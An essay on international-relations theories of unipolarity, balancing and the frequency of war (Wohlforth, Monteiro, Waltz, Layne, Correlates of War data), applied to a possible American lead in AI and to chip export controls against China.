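Gilpin and Organski mostly explain why losing dominance is dangerous. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that dominance itself brings peace, using the United States after the Soviet collapse as his case. He expected no state to be able to match the United States in any of the main elements of power for decades.

Rivalry over leadership should therefore disappear. A major power would be foolish to adopt a policy that could succeed only if it beat the United States in a war or a long contest, or even one that attracted concentrated American hostility. Wohlforth also expected the leader to calm quarrels among other states. It has the means and the motive to maintain alliances and security institutions, so the states under its protection don't have to arm against one another. In a passage that Monteiro quotes, he adds that once the leader takes sides, "there can be little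 doubt about which party will prevail". Finally, second-rank states do better by bandwagoning, since balancing against so strong a state is too great a burden.

Ten years later Wohlforth added that states have less reason to fight over status when everyone knows which one ranks first. He conceded that nobody could test this conclusively, because governments mix the desire for status with so many other aims.

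Wohlforth never said that unipolarity ends war. He thought his argument applied less to rivalries between regional powers, and to a second-rank state's quarrel with a weak neighbour that has no close ties to the leader. The argument also depends on what the leader does, and he considered American withdrawal from world affairs the main threat to the unipolar order. Monteiro notes that the argument closely resembles the Defense Planning Guidance of 1992, a Pentagon draft about preventing the rise of new rivals, which officials dropped after it leaked. Anthropic's 2026 paper relies on similar logic.

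### Monteiro's weak states without a patron

Monteiro agrees that unipolarity rules out war between great powers, but objects that Wohlforth pays too little attention to other states. He divides these into major powers, which can deter the unipole, and minor powers, which cannot. This gives six possible pairs of opponents.

| Who fights whom | Wohlforth's expectation in 1999 | Monteiro's expectation |
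|---|---|---|
| Two great powers | Impossible, as there is only one | Impossible |
| The unipole and a major power | Very unlikely, as no major power could win | Very unlikely, as major powers are safe enough to accommodate the unipole |
| The unipole and a minor power | Unlikely, as resistance costs too much | Likely if the unipole seeks dominance |
| Two major powers | Unlikely, as the unipole keeps order | Possible if the unipole withdraws or is busy elsewhere |
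| A major power and a minor power | Possible | Possible, and likelier if the unipole withdraws |
| Two minor powers | Possible | Possible, and likelier if the unipole withdraws |

The disagreement is mainly over the unipole's wars against minor powers. In a world with two or more great powers, a weak state that one of them threatens can look to another for protection, but a local dispute can then grow into a confrontation between the great powers. Under unipolarity the dispute stays local, but the weak state has no protector. Other major powers can't project enough force to protect it, and they have little reason to try because their own survival is secure. Monteiro calls the weak state's position "extreme self-help".

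Most weak states will accommodate the unipole. Some will not, either because the unipole has allied itself with their regional enemies or because they value the existing order so little that they would rather gamble than accept it. Monteiro calls these states recalcitrant minor powers and compares them to Japan in 1941 and to Egypt and Syria in 1973, which attacked opponents they knew to be stronger. These minor powers can't be sure that a restrained unipole will stay restrained, so they try to arm, and nuclear weapons protect them best.

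The unipole has good reasons to stop weak states from building nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed opponent is almost impossible to coerce or overthrow, its neighbours may start arming too, and other states may follow its example. The unipole therefore demands that the weak state give up its programme. The weak state may refuse, because agreeing would certainly leave it vulnerable, while it would only probably lose a war. The unipole may then attack before the weapons are ready.

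How often this happens depends on the unipole's strategy, and Monteiro distinguishes three. Under defensive dominance, the unipole tries to preserve existing borders, alignments and the global distribution of power. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one of them in its own favour. Under disengagement, it lets others change them.

Monteiro thinks that even defensive dominance, the strategy Wohlforth assumed, leads to war. Besides trying to arm, weak states may test how much change the unipole will tolerate. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that the United States would accept it. After Iraq's defeat, his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that "we don't have a patron anymore" and thought a Soviet patron would have prevented the war. In 1999 Serbia misjudged how much of its violence in Kosovo the United States would tolerate. It hoped for help from Russia,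 but Russia ended up pressing it to accept NATO's terms.

Offensive dominance makes these wars more likely because the unipole makes demands that threaten the other government's survival. Monteiro's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. China, France and Russia opposed it at the United Nations but did little to prevent it. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the United States that their country had nuclear weapons. The invasion was meant partly to prevent proliferation, but it seems to have encouraged it elsewhere.

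Disengagement spares the unipole these wars but leaves other regions to their own rivalries. Monteiro adds that only complete disengagement works. If the unipole keeps some alliances or foreign bases, weak states will still fear it and arm, while other states are freer to fight. He has no case of a fully disengaged unipole to support this. His closest example is the Kargil war of 1999 between India and Pakistan, which began while American forces were busy over Kosovo, although he acknowledges that Pakistan had been planning such an operation for years. The case also supports Wohlforth to some extent, because Pakistan withdrew after President Bill Clinton told it to.

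Monteiro offers these cases as illustrations rather than tests, because the unipolar period had been short. He also says he is identifying routes to war, not ranking unipolar, bipolar and multipolar systems. So even if he is right, unipolarity could be safer than the alternatives.

### Wohlforth's reply

In *Article Review 17* for the scholarly network H-Diplo, Wohlforth (2012) largely accepted the criticism of his theory. He conceded that dominance alone doesn't explain peace among the major powers, and that the leader also has to choose to provide security in the most important regions. He also agreed that his earlier argument hadn't explicitly addressed how major and minor powers interact.

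But Wohlforth rejected the conclusion, insisting that unipolarity was "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." In his view, a theory can only be about whether one kind of system is more warlike than another, so Monteiro could not avoid comparing them. Monteiro had already done so when he called unipolarity the most conflict-prone system on two measures of great powers' involvement in war. Wohlforth thought these measures were a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan", and preferred measures such as the chance that any person would die in organised violence. He wrote this ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the record of conflict needs to be counted separately.

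Wohlforth's doubts about the mechanism are more damaging. In Monteiro's theory, weak states are in danger because they have no patron, but patrons are often unreliable, and they can prolong or spread wars as well as prevent them. North Vietnam had both Soviet and Chinese support, but this didn't keep the Americans out and probably prolonged the war. Monteiro needs to show that weak states were safer when there were two great powers, and he doesn't. Wohlforth also couldn't see how a theory about states explained the war in Afghanistan, which involved al-Qaeda and then a long insurgency. He estimated that the counterinsurgency campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan accounted for well over 90% of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990.

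Wohlforth believed that unipolarity permitted these wars but didn't require them, so Washington could learn to avoid them. After Korea and Vietnam, it had turned to proxies and covert operations, and the bad experience in Iraq might restrain it again. Monteiro's theory, by contrast, implies that conflict will continue for as long as the United States is dominant. If Wohlforth is right, a careful government in a new period of American dominance could have the benefits without most of the wars.

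Together, the two scholars' arguments describe a tradeoff. A dominant power removes the conditions for a war over leadership, which would be the worst kind, but it may fight more small wars itself. Someone mainly worried about a third world war should accept that tradeoff if it is real. Citizens of a recalcitrant minor power would probably disagree, because the small wars could be fought against them.

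### Is China a rival or a major power?

Both theories assume that the leader has no equal, which an American lead in AI would not by itself guarantee. Monteiro's category of major powers includes both China and North Korea, and he said differences within it hardly mattered for his purposes. Brooks and Wohlforth later judged that the United States would long remain the only state able to be a superpower. But they also judged that China was "in a class by itself" and that the concept of unipolarity couldn't account for it.

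If China is a major power in Monteiro's sense, we should expect the United States and China to avoid war even if American AI is well ahead. China's nuclear arsenal would be as much the reason as the American lead. Wohlforth's assurance that no rival can hope to win is weaker here than in 1999, because China doesn't need to win a worldwide contest to fight over Taiwan. It might need only brief local superiority, or a belief that Washington would back down.

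China's strength also matters to weak states, because a government that Washington threatens could ask Beijing for weapons, chips and AI models a year or two behind the best. Beijing might not be able to defend that government, but could make it much harder to coerce. A world with one AI power might then resemble the Cold War more than 1991, with local quarrels drawing in both Washington and Beijing.

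Iran is the clearest candidate for a recalcitrant minor power. It has no nuclear weapons and is hostile to American allies in its region. Monteiro predicted in 2011 that the United States might use force against Iran's nuclear programme, and American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea, which Monteiro treated as a recalcitrant minor power in the 1990s, has since acquired a nuclear deterrent. He also named Cuba and Venezuela, though he thought being near the United States would make them careful.

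A wide American lead in AI might make more governments feel threatened, since cyberattacks and AI-assisted subversion don't require American troops nearby. Such a government might steal advanced models, adapt openly released ones, or turn to nuclear weapons. AI could also weaken a restraint on the United States. Monteiro expects the mounting cost of wars, and opposition to them at home, to push a unipole towards disengagement eventually. That pressure would ease if autonomous weapons let the United States fight small wars with fewer American deaths and less money.

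The policy Anthropic recommends may count as offensive dominance under Monteiro's definitions. Keeping a lead would be defensive, since it preserves the distribution of power. Widening a lead of several months to one or two years, and drawing more countries into the American camp, would shift both the distribution of power and other states' alignments in America's favour. Monteiro classifies a strategy by its aims, so it can be offensive even when the state pursues those aims peacefully, though he doubts that persuasion alone would achieve them. Other governments may see little difference between an America that wants a larger margin of safety and one that wants to dominate them.

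Chip controls are also in tension with Monteiro's account of how a dominant power keeps its position. According to its publisher's summary, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro 2014) argues that the United States can preserve its military preponderance only if it stays engaged abroad and accommodates China's economic growth. His earlier article argues that major powers accept the unipole partly because they benefit from the system it leads. If China couldn't buy the chips for a transformative technology, it would benefit less and have more reason to challenge the United States. Amodei wants China to share in AI's civilian benefits, but the same chips can train models for medicine and for war. Washington would therefore have to offer access to finished products without the means of making them, which Beijing might not regard as accommodation.

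Monteiro's theory would no longer apply if one power's lead were large enough to defeat China's nuclear deterrent. He wrote that hegemony might replace anarchy if the unipole could disarm every other state in a first strike, which he thought unlikely. But if AI made such a strike possible against China, China would lose what makes it a major power. It would then have the same reasons to arm or resist as Iraq or Iran, and far more means to do so.

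## Do other states combine against a dominant one?

Wohlforth expected second-rank states to side with a dominant power because they would lose too much by resisting it. Waltz expected some of them to resist. In 2000 he called unipolarity the least durable distribution of power, for two reasons. A dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself. And even if it behaves moderately, weaker states can't be sure how it will behave later, so some build up their own strength or look for allies. The dominant state's good intentions don't remove their worry, since it decides for itself what peace and justice require. His examples of resistance were the European states that opposed Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

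If he was right, an American lead in AI would alarm other governments whatever Washington intended. Anthropic hopes the American coalition will grow along with the lead, and that hope would then be at least partly mistaken.

Waltz and Christopher Layne, another neorealist, forecast in 1993 that American predominance would soon provoke new great powers to rise. Layne expected a multipolar world between 2000 and 2010. By 2000 Waltz had to explain why so little had happened. He wrote that enough great powers had survived earlier great wars to form a new balance quickly, but the Soviet collapse left only one. He thought the most likely new great powers were China, Japan and a European coalition, perhaps under German leadership, with Russia following much later. He expected China to become one "even without trying very hard", and Japan to eventually want nuclear weapons.

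Waltz admitted that his theory could predict that a balance would return but not when. He also denied that the theory would be refuted if more states bandwagoned than balanced, because many states are too weak to balance. Both qualifications are sensible, but together they leave very few events that could count against the theory.

Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, was more willing to concede a mistake. He wrote that the forecasts had obviously been wrong and gave three main reasons. Neorealists had overlooked that second-rank powers would feel pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. They hadn't foreseen that Russia, China, Germany and Japan would all have serious internal problems. And they hadn't understood that it is harder to balance against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising.

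### Do states respond to power or to threats?

The political scientist Stephen Walt offered a different explanation for why no such coalition had formed. He argued that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its power, how near it is, how well suited its forces are to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. The Quincy Institute's *Why Europe Can't Get Its Military Act Together* (2024) describes the typical danger that leads states to balance as a nearby great power with a strong army and ambitions to change the existing order. The Soviet Union fitted that description for Western Europe, which therefore allied with the stronger but more distant United States.

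On this account, the United States seemed tolerable after 1991 because it was an ocean away from the other major powers and didn't want their land. Most of those powers also had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Layne objected that three of Walt's four factors are closely related to military power, so it is hard to tell whether past coalitions formed against power or against threat. He also thought intentions matter less as power becomes more concentrated. A state that misjudges one of several great powers can find allies against it, but if there is only one great power, nobody can correct the mistake.

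In Walt's theory, states feel less threatened by distant powers than by nearby ones. AI would partly weaken this effect, because an American army has to cross the Pacific to threaten China but a cyberattack does not. On the other hand, a state can build better models without conquering territory, and conquest is what most frightened the states that combined against Napoleon and Hitler.

Few states armed against the United States in the 1990s, so some scholars looked for milder resistance. They used the term "soft balancing" for attempts to restrain a dominant state through diplomacy, international law and institutions, or economic measures. The standard example is French, German and Russian opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which denied the United States the UN Security Council's approval but didn't stop the war.

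In *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) had already dismissed this sort of thing as rhetoric. Real balancing requires economic and political sacrifices, they argued, and no major power was making them. Most major powers had been spending a shrinking share of national income on their militaries since 1995. The "strategic partnership" between China and Russia consisted mostly of sales of old Soviet weapon designs, which suited a weak buyer and a weak seller. In a later article they added that governments opposed American policies for ordinary reasons, such as trade, regional security or winning elections, and would have done so even if they had no wish to restrain American power. Other critics said that "soft balancing" was a new name for diplomatic friction. They had a point, because if every disagreement counts as balancing, the theory can't be proved wrong. But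 it would be odd to ignore everything short of an arms race, particularly in a competition over technology.

Layne describes two intermediate forms that are more useful here. In "economic prebalancing", a state tries to close the economic and technological gap before building up its military, because an early build-up might provoke the leader. Layne thought China was doing this in 2006 and took its talk of a "peaceful rise" as a sign that it feared an American attack. In "leash-slipping", states that don't expect the leader to attack them build up their militaries anyway, so they can follow an independent foreign policy. Layne found three cases of it among America's allies.

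### The record outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence for Waltz's theory comes from Europe since about 1500, where no state dominated the rest for long. Theorists developed the idea to explain that system, so European evidence alone can't show that it holds everywhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of other systems, including the Middle East under Assyria, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States, the Americas before and after Columbus, and early modern East Asia.

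Kaufman and colleagues counted an action as balancing only if it was aimed at the state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joined the strongest power against a hated neighbour was bandwagoning, even if the neighbour was the more immediate danger. Copying the leader's weapons or institutions counted as internal balancing. They used "hegemony" much as Monteiro does, but allowed it to cover only part of a system, so they could ask how much of the system one state controlled. They also examined whether states resisted a rising power separately from whether they stopped it, since states might resist, as the theory predicts, and still lose.

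These cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". In China, for example, the state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC. Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons why resistance fails. Each threatened state leaves it to the others to resist. Governments aren't sure which rival is the real danger, and weakening one may help another to dominate. The rising power can buy off some opponents or bribe their officials. Powerful people inside a threatened state often block reforms that would strengthen it, because those reforms would hurt their own interests.

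These findings make it hard to defend the claim that balancing is a general law. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva that summarises a review of four books, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version might be defensible, but only if it claims that states face pressure to balance without predicting that balances will result.

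The ancient cases are a less reliable guide to how easily a state could dominate the world now. Empires such as Qin's grew richer by taking farmland and taxing the people on it, and their rivals had no nuclear weapons. Kaufman and colleagues argue that hegemony is easier when a state can turn its gains into further gains, and AI could bring that condition back. Amodei thinks a temporary lead might last because AI can help build better AI. Anthropic makes the same argument about chips, which let a company run more experiments and so find better algorithms. If they are right, the leader's advantage would grow as a conquering empire's did, and rivals would have less time to respond.

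The China-centred system in East Asia suggests that states may accept a dominant power even when they can resist it. In the volume, David Kang studies the region from 1300 to 1900 and attributes its stability to a combination of Chinese power, trade, shared ideas and an accepted ranking of states. Korea and Vietnam acknowledged China's higher rank and sent tribute, but largely governed themselves. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592 on the way to attacking China, Korea fought on the Chinese side. But Vietnam's acceptance had limits. Ming China annexed Vietnam in 1407, and the Vietnamese drove its armies out twenty years later. The peoples of the northern steppe accepted China's rank much less readily, and in 1644 the Manchus took Beijing.

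This is the closest historical parallel to the coalition that Anthropic hopes for. Korea received trade and protection while keeping control of its own affairs, which suggests what such a coalition might require. China today has little reason to expect a similar arrangement from the United States. To reach one with India or Brazil, the United States would have to give them dependable access to AI and leave them fairly free to decide how to use it.

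### Land powers and sea powers

European history supports Waltz less than it seems to, because European states treated dominant armies and dominant navies differently. Jack Levy and William Thompson (2007) examined five centuries of great-power alliances in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*. They report that great powers in Europe regularly combined against a land power that came close to hegemony, but not against a leading land power that was further from it.

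Other states did not generally combine against the leading sea power. Levy and Thompson (2010) found in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that as power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. The leading sea power also attracted more and larger alliances than its opponents did. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. On their reading, it is not surprising that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

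The pattern has exceptions. France, Spain and the Netherlands fought Britain during the American War of Independence, when Britain had the leading navy. Only a handful of states have led at sea in five hundred years, so a few unusual cases could affect the result. But the pattern is still the best evidence that an American lead need not produce a hostile coalition, because the United States is a distant naval power with an interest in trade.

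If other states tolerate the leading sea power because it mainly wants to trade with them, they may be less tolerant of a leader that uses export controls to decide who may buy the most important goods. US controls mainly target China, but they have affected other countries too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including NATO members such as Poland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

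### Why coalitions are slow to form

Distance protects a dominant state because its possible opponents find it less threatening and are closer to one another than to it. Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out that China, Russia, Japan and Germany could not arm against the United States without first alarming their neighbours. A stronger China would worry Japan and India long before it could match American power worldwide, and they would probably turn to the United States for help.

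The second problem is finding a state willing to go first. Layne explains that a coalition needs one member strong enough to attract the others and shield them from punishment. Without one, a government that organises resistance first risks becoming a target while the rest wait. Some may even help the leader in exchange for a reward. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) gave this behaviour its name. These difficulties grow with the leader's advantage, so organised resistance to a state might be weakest when that state is most powerful.

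Brooks and Wohlforth went further and said that subordinate states had never joined to topple a hegemon once it was established. Assyria fits this claim poorly. It dominated the Middle East for about a century, but in 612 BC the Babylonians, whom it had ruled, and the Medes, from beyond its eastern border, sacked its capital, Nineveh. Fighting over the Assyrian throne had weakened the empire by then. Still, their general point seems right, and Layne came to agree with it. States have a better chance of stopping a rising power than of removing it once it is established.

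This distinction helps Anthropic's critics. The United States was already predominant in 2002, but in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead in AI models at only several months and proposed to widen it. China's position is therefore closer to that of the states that resisted Louis XIV than to that of a province in an established empire, so it has more reason to act early and more hope of success.

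### How far does China bear Layne out?

China has become much stronger than most defenders of unipolarity expected. Brooks and Wohlforth cited Chinese intelligence estimates that in 2020 China would have between just over a third and just over half of American capabilities. They also thought a global challenge was unlikely for the foreseeable future. By 2020 China's economy was about 70% as large as America's at market exchange rates. The Pentagon estimates that China's stock of nuclear warheads grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth still placed the United States safely above China. Shifrinson (2023) disputed this in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* but agreed that the United States remained the most powerful country. Toft acknowledges in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* that neorealists may have been right to predict the return of great-power politics.

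Layne and Waltz said new powers would rise because unbalanced American power alarmed them, but that fear explains only part of China's rise. China's rapid growth began with the economic reforms of 1978, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower and China was moving closer to the United States. Its leaders wanted a richer country and would have wanted one however many great powers there were. Fear of America explains more of how they spent the money, especially on missiles and ships that could keep American forces away from Taiwan. So Layne was largely right about China's military build-up and less so about the growth that paid for it. He also expected the change about a decade too soon.

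China has not attracted a coalition either. Its one formal defence ally is North Korea. Russia is much closer to China than Brooks and Wohlforth expected, and declared a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022, but the two have no defence treaty. Japan has begun a large increase in military spending, and Australia has agreed to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States, both largely because of China. Germany and Japan, two of Waltz's candidates for great-power status, remain American allies without nuclear weapons. So far, China has built up its own power while many of its neighbours have sided with the United States. This supports Waltz on internal balancing and Walt on alliances.

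### China's drive for its own chips

The same pattern is visible in AI. China's attempt to make its own advanced chips is internal balancing in the sense that Kaufman and colleagues use, because it copies the technology on which the leading state's advantage rests. The attempt is hard to explain by ordinary commerce alone, although any industrial country would like a profitable chip industry. Brooks and Wohlforth proposed that a state that is balancing should be willing to make sacrifices for it. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged the country's technology companies from buying Nvidia chips that the companies wanted and Washington had permitted Nvidia to sell. Beijing accepted slower progress in AI in order to become less dependent.

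Anthropic argues that the American controls didn't cause this effort, because China's main programmes are older. The government set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025, a plan for leadership in advanced industries, in 2015. The broad American controls on AI chips came in October 2022. These dates show that Beijing wanted independence from foreign chips before Washington withheld them.

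It doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Before them, a Chinese AI company could buy Nvidia's chips, which were better than anything a Chinese supplier could offer, and had no commercial reason to help a Chinese chipmaker improve. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had no other supplier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure that had given Chinese companies more determination and more government support. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half in four years. Huang had an obvious interest in selling to China, and Anthropic has an interest in the controls because it competes with the Chinese developers they hold back.

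Both claims could be true, because Huang was describing China's effort and Anthropic is describing its results. The controls may have made China try harder while also making it less likely to succeed soon. Anthropic says there is little evidence that China's programme will challenge American and allied leadership in advanced chips, and points to the projection that Huawei's small output will shrink further relative to Nvidia's. Chinese factories can't get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

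Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said the effect of receiving restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge" and dismissed worries that imports would slow self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, withholding chips may not speed up self-sufficiency much either. But someone who badly wants to import chips would be likely to say this.

Refusing to sell China finished chips probably raises demand for Chinese ones, while refusing to sell it chipmaking machines limits how many it can produce. A government that enforced the first control strictly and the second loosely would give Chinese chipmakers both customers and tools. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it complains that gaps in the equipment controls speed up China's self-sufficiency, and it wants those gaps closed. On the available evidence, the controls seem to have sped up China's existing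 effort to become self-sufficient, and the equipment restrictions seem to have limited what that effort can achieve so far.

How much this matters depends on timing. A country may need ten years or more to build an advanced chip industry, but Amodei expected an American lead to last two years at most. If a short lead can become permanent, Chinese chips may arrive too late to restore a balance. If AI changes national power more slowly, as steam engines and electricity did, China has time to catch up using its own chips. Washington could no longer cut off its supply, and would have lost one of its main sources of influence over Chinese AI.

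### Open models and sovereign AI

Chinese companies have also released many strong open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. These models reduce other countries' dependence on American companies, so they look like a way to balance against the United States. A ministry in Indonesia or Kenya that has downloaded a model can run it without permission from Washington or Beijing.

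Anthropic's 2026 paper imagines this on a large scale in its unfavourable scenario, with Huawei and Alibaba data centres running cheaper, slightly worse models across much of the developing world. But the paper also reports that companies elsewhere have been slow to adopt Chinese open models, and that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models private. A government that relied on open models to weaken American influence would presumably want the best ones to stay open. The move towards private models suggests that the companies opened their models mainly to win users and attention, and that Beijing benefited from a business decision it hadn't made. Beijing could still encourage or forbid such releases later.

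America's friends are also investing in independence. Governments use the phrase "sovereign AI" for the ability to build or run AI on their own territory and under their own laws. In February 2025 the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build national models. India has a public programme worth over $1 billion to provide computing power and develop its own models.

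These programmes are closer to Layne's leash-slipping than to balancing. South Korea and the members of the European Union don't want an American company or president to be able to switch off a technology their hospitals and armies depend on, but they don't fear an American invasion. So far they have gained only limited independence, because most of the new data centres use American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 of them. Nvidia has promoted sovereign AI enthusiastically, which it would be unlikely to do if the programmes threatened its position.

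The United Arab Emirates moved further towards the American side. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to cut ties with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. In 2025 the US government backed a huge data centre complex in Abu Dhabi that would run on American chips. This is bandwagoning for profit, and is what Anthropic means when it says that a lead makes the United States a more attractive partner. The Emirates could also bargain for good terms because they had a Chinese alternative. If a wider American lead made that alternative worthless, small partners would have less bargaining power and more reason to worry about how the United States would treat them.

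## Which kind of system has had the most war?

Since 1816, wars involving a great power have been most frequent, and by far the deadliest, when there were several great powers. Such wars were rarest during the Cold War, when there were two great powers. Yet as the only great power, the United States has spent a larger share of its time at war than earlier great powers did on average. These results all depend on what researchers choose to count, and none settles whether polarity was the cause.

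Most of the figures come from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer founded in the 1960s. It lists wars between states since 1816 that killed at least 1,000 soldiers. The list is standard but has errors. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* applied the project's own rules to its 95 wars and found that over 30% needed a correction to at least one key entry, such as who took part, who started the war, or whether there was a war.

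### Measuring inequality instead of counting powers

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published an influential early test in 1972, covering 1820 to 1965. They didn't count poles. They measured how unequally the major powers shared population, industry and military strength, using an index of concentration:

Concentration = √[(sum of squared power shares − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

N is the number of major powers. The index is 0 if all of them are equal and 1 if one has everything. Economists use the same sum of squares to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

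This index doesn't measure polarity. Suppose there are five major powers. If two of them hold 40% of the capabilities each and the other three split the remaining 20% evenly, the index is 0.41. If one holds 50% and the other four hold 12.5% each, the index is 0.375. The world with two leading powers scores as more concentrated than the world with one, so we can't use a correlation between concentration and peace to judge which is safer. *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power* (Mansfield, 1993) argues that scholars should treat concentration as a separate feature of the distribution of power.

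Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found less war in the nineteenth century when the major powers were closer to equal, as balance-of-power theorists expect, but less war in the twentieth when capabilities were more concentrated, as believers in preponderance expect. The twentieth-century result depends heavily on the two world wars. They dominate that century's figures because the study measured war in nation-months, so each state adds one for every month it fights. Concentration was also at its lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, according to Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984).

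Both camps may have been right about part of the range. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most common at middle levels of concentration and less common at either end, so the relationship looks like an inverted U. He also split the concentration index into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, and found that the effect of each depended on the level of the other. If the curve is real, a country that moves from rough equality to a commanding lead has to pass through the most dangerous levels of concentration, which is a problem for anyone who recommends high concentration because it is peaceful.

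Travlos (2020), in *Publication Summary*, describes a newer study he did with Daniel Geller, which tests several of these measures on the 192 years from 1816 to 2007. When they tested each measure separately, years with more major powers had more wars, and years in which the leading power held a larger share of capabilities had fewer. That favours Wohlforth and Gilpin. But when they put all the measures into one model, wars were deadlier when the leader's share was larger and less deadly when there were more major powers. Concentration went with fewer and less deadly wars.

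A leader's share and overall concentration tend to rise together, so when they appear to have opposite effects, it is hard to rely much on either estimate. The most consistent result was that wars were fewer and less deadly when the major powers consulted one another, joined inclusive alliances and avoided alliances aimed at each other. Travlos concludes that peace depends on unequal power combined with this kind of cooperation, and that cooperation could offset some of the harm from a decline in American power.

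His data can't be used to compare one power with two, though, because they never include fewer than four major powers. The Correlates of War project counts seven from 1991 onwards (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan), so these regressions treat Monteiro's one-power world as having seven powers. The project's capability index is also an odd measure of power in recent decades. As the Stimson Center points out, it relies on traditional indicators such as population and steel production, and by 2007 it ranked China above the United States. It would not register a lead in AI models.

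### Fewer wars or smaller ones?

Wayman tried to settle Waltz's argument with Deutsch and Singer by separating the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances, since people use "bipolarity" to describe both. He called a system "power bipolar" if the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' capabilities. To measure alliances, he divided the combined number of blocs and unattached major powers by the total number of major powers. The two measures were almost unrelated between 1815 and 1965, with a correlation of 0.01.

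By his measure, power was multipolar for 34% of the period, and 27% of the major powers' wars began in those years. Wars were slightly rarer under multipolarity, though the difference could easily be chance. But three quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those under bipolarity were small. This fits Waltz's view that two self-reliant powers can keep a quarrel from spreading.

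Wayman's bipolar years are not mostly the Cold War, which weakens the result's support for Waltz. He classifies about two thirds of the whole period as bipolar, so the category must include much of the nineteenth century, which Waltz and Monteiro regard as multipolar. Other scholars would count many of the small "bipolar" wars as multipolar.

The alliance results differ between the centuries too. In the twentieth century, less war followed when alliances became less polarised (a correlation of −0.48), as Deutsch and Singer would predict, but in the nineteenth, more war followed (0.31). Wayman suggests that nineteenth-century governments that expected war may have left their blocs to keep their options open, so that looser alliances were a symptom of hostility. He had no measure of hostility to test this.

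Going further back in history adds more bipolar cases. In 1991 the political scientist Ted Hopf compared two periods of European history, 1495–1521, which he classed as multipolar, and 1521–59, which he classed as bipolar. The second period was only slightly calmer, though it should have been much calmer if polarity mattered as much as Waltz thought. Hopf's explanation, which James Fearon discusses in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, is that the balance between attack and defence had stayed about the same. Hopf included in this balance military technology, leaders' beliefs about war, and how easily a conqueror could use captured resources.

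In *Polarity and International Stability*, a 1993 exchange with Hopf, Midlarsky replied that the effect of polarity depends on scarcity. He thought this could explain both Hopf's result and the increase in conflict under multipolarity in the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries. The proposal is reasonable, but it defends the theory by adding a condition, and we can't tell from two periods of Italian wars and Habsburg conflicts whether that condition is the right one.

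The longer record also shows that the amount of war can vary widely within one kind of system. *War in the modern great power system* (Levy, 2014; first published in 1983) covers great-power wars from 1495 to 1975. These wars became less frequent but more serious over time, and the nineteenth century was exceptionally peaceful. Most scholars call both the nineteenth century and the years 1914–45 multipolar, so something other than the number of great powers must explain why the nineteenth century was so much less violent.

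Ranking the systems also requires deciding how many small wars are as bad as one big one. The Stimson Center reads the academic literature as showing more wars under multipolarity, but mostly civil wars and low-level conflicts. It suggests that the United States might prefer this to a higher risk of war between great powers. Wayman found slightly fewer wars under multipolarity, but much larger ones. The two disagree about both the number and the size of wars, partly because Wayman counted only wars between states and the Stimson Center includes civil wars.

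### Monteiro's count

Monteiro's theory predicts that a lone great power will fight weak states that have no protector. Before presenting the theory, he counted wars since 1816. He used the Correlates of War list of great powers for the years up to 1945, then treated the United States and the Soviet Union as the only great powers until 1989, and the United States as the only one after that. The table gives his figures, with wars per calendar year added in the last row.

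| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–89 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 130 | 44 | 22 |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Multipolarity has had the most wars per calendar year, but unipolarity has had the most per great-power year, more than four times as many as multipolarity. A great-power year is one great power in one year, so 1900, when there were eight great powers, counts as eight great-power years. Bipolarity has had the fewest wars by either measure.

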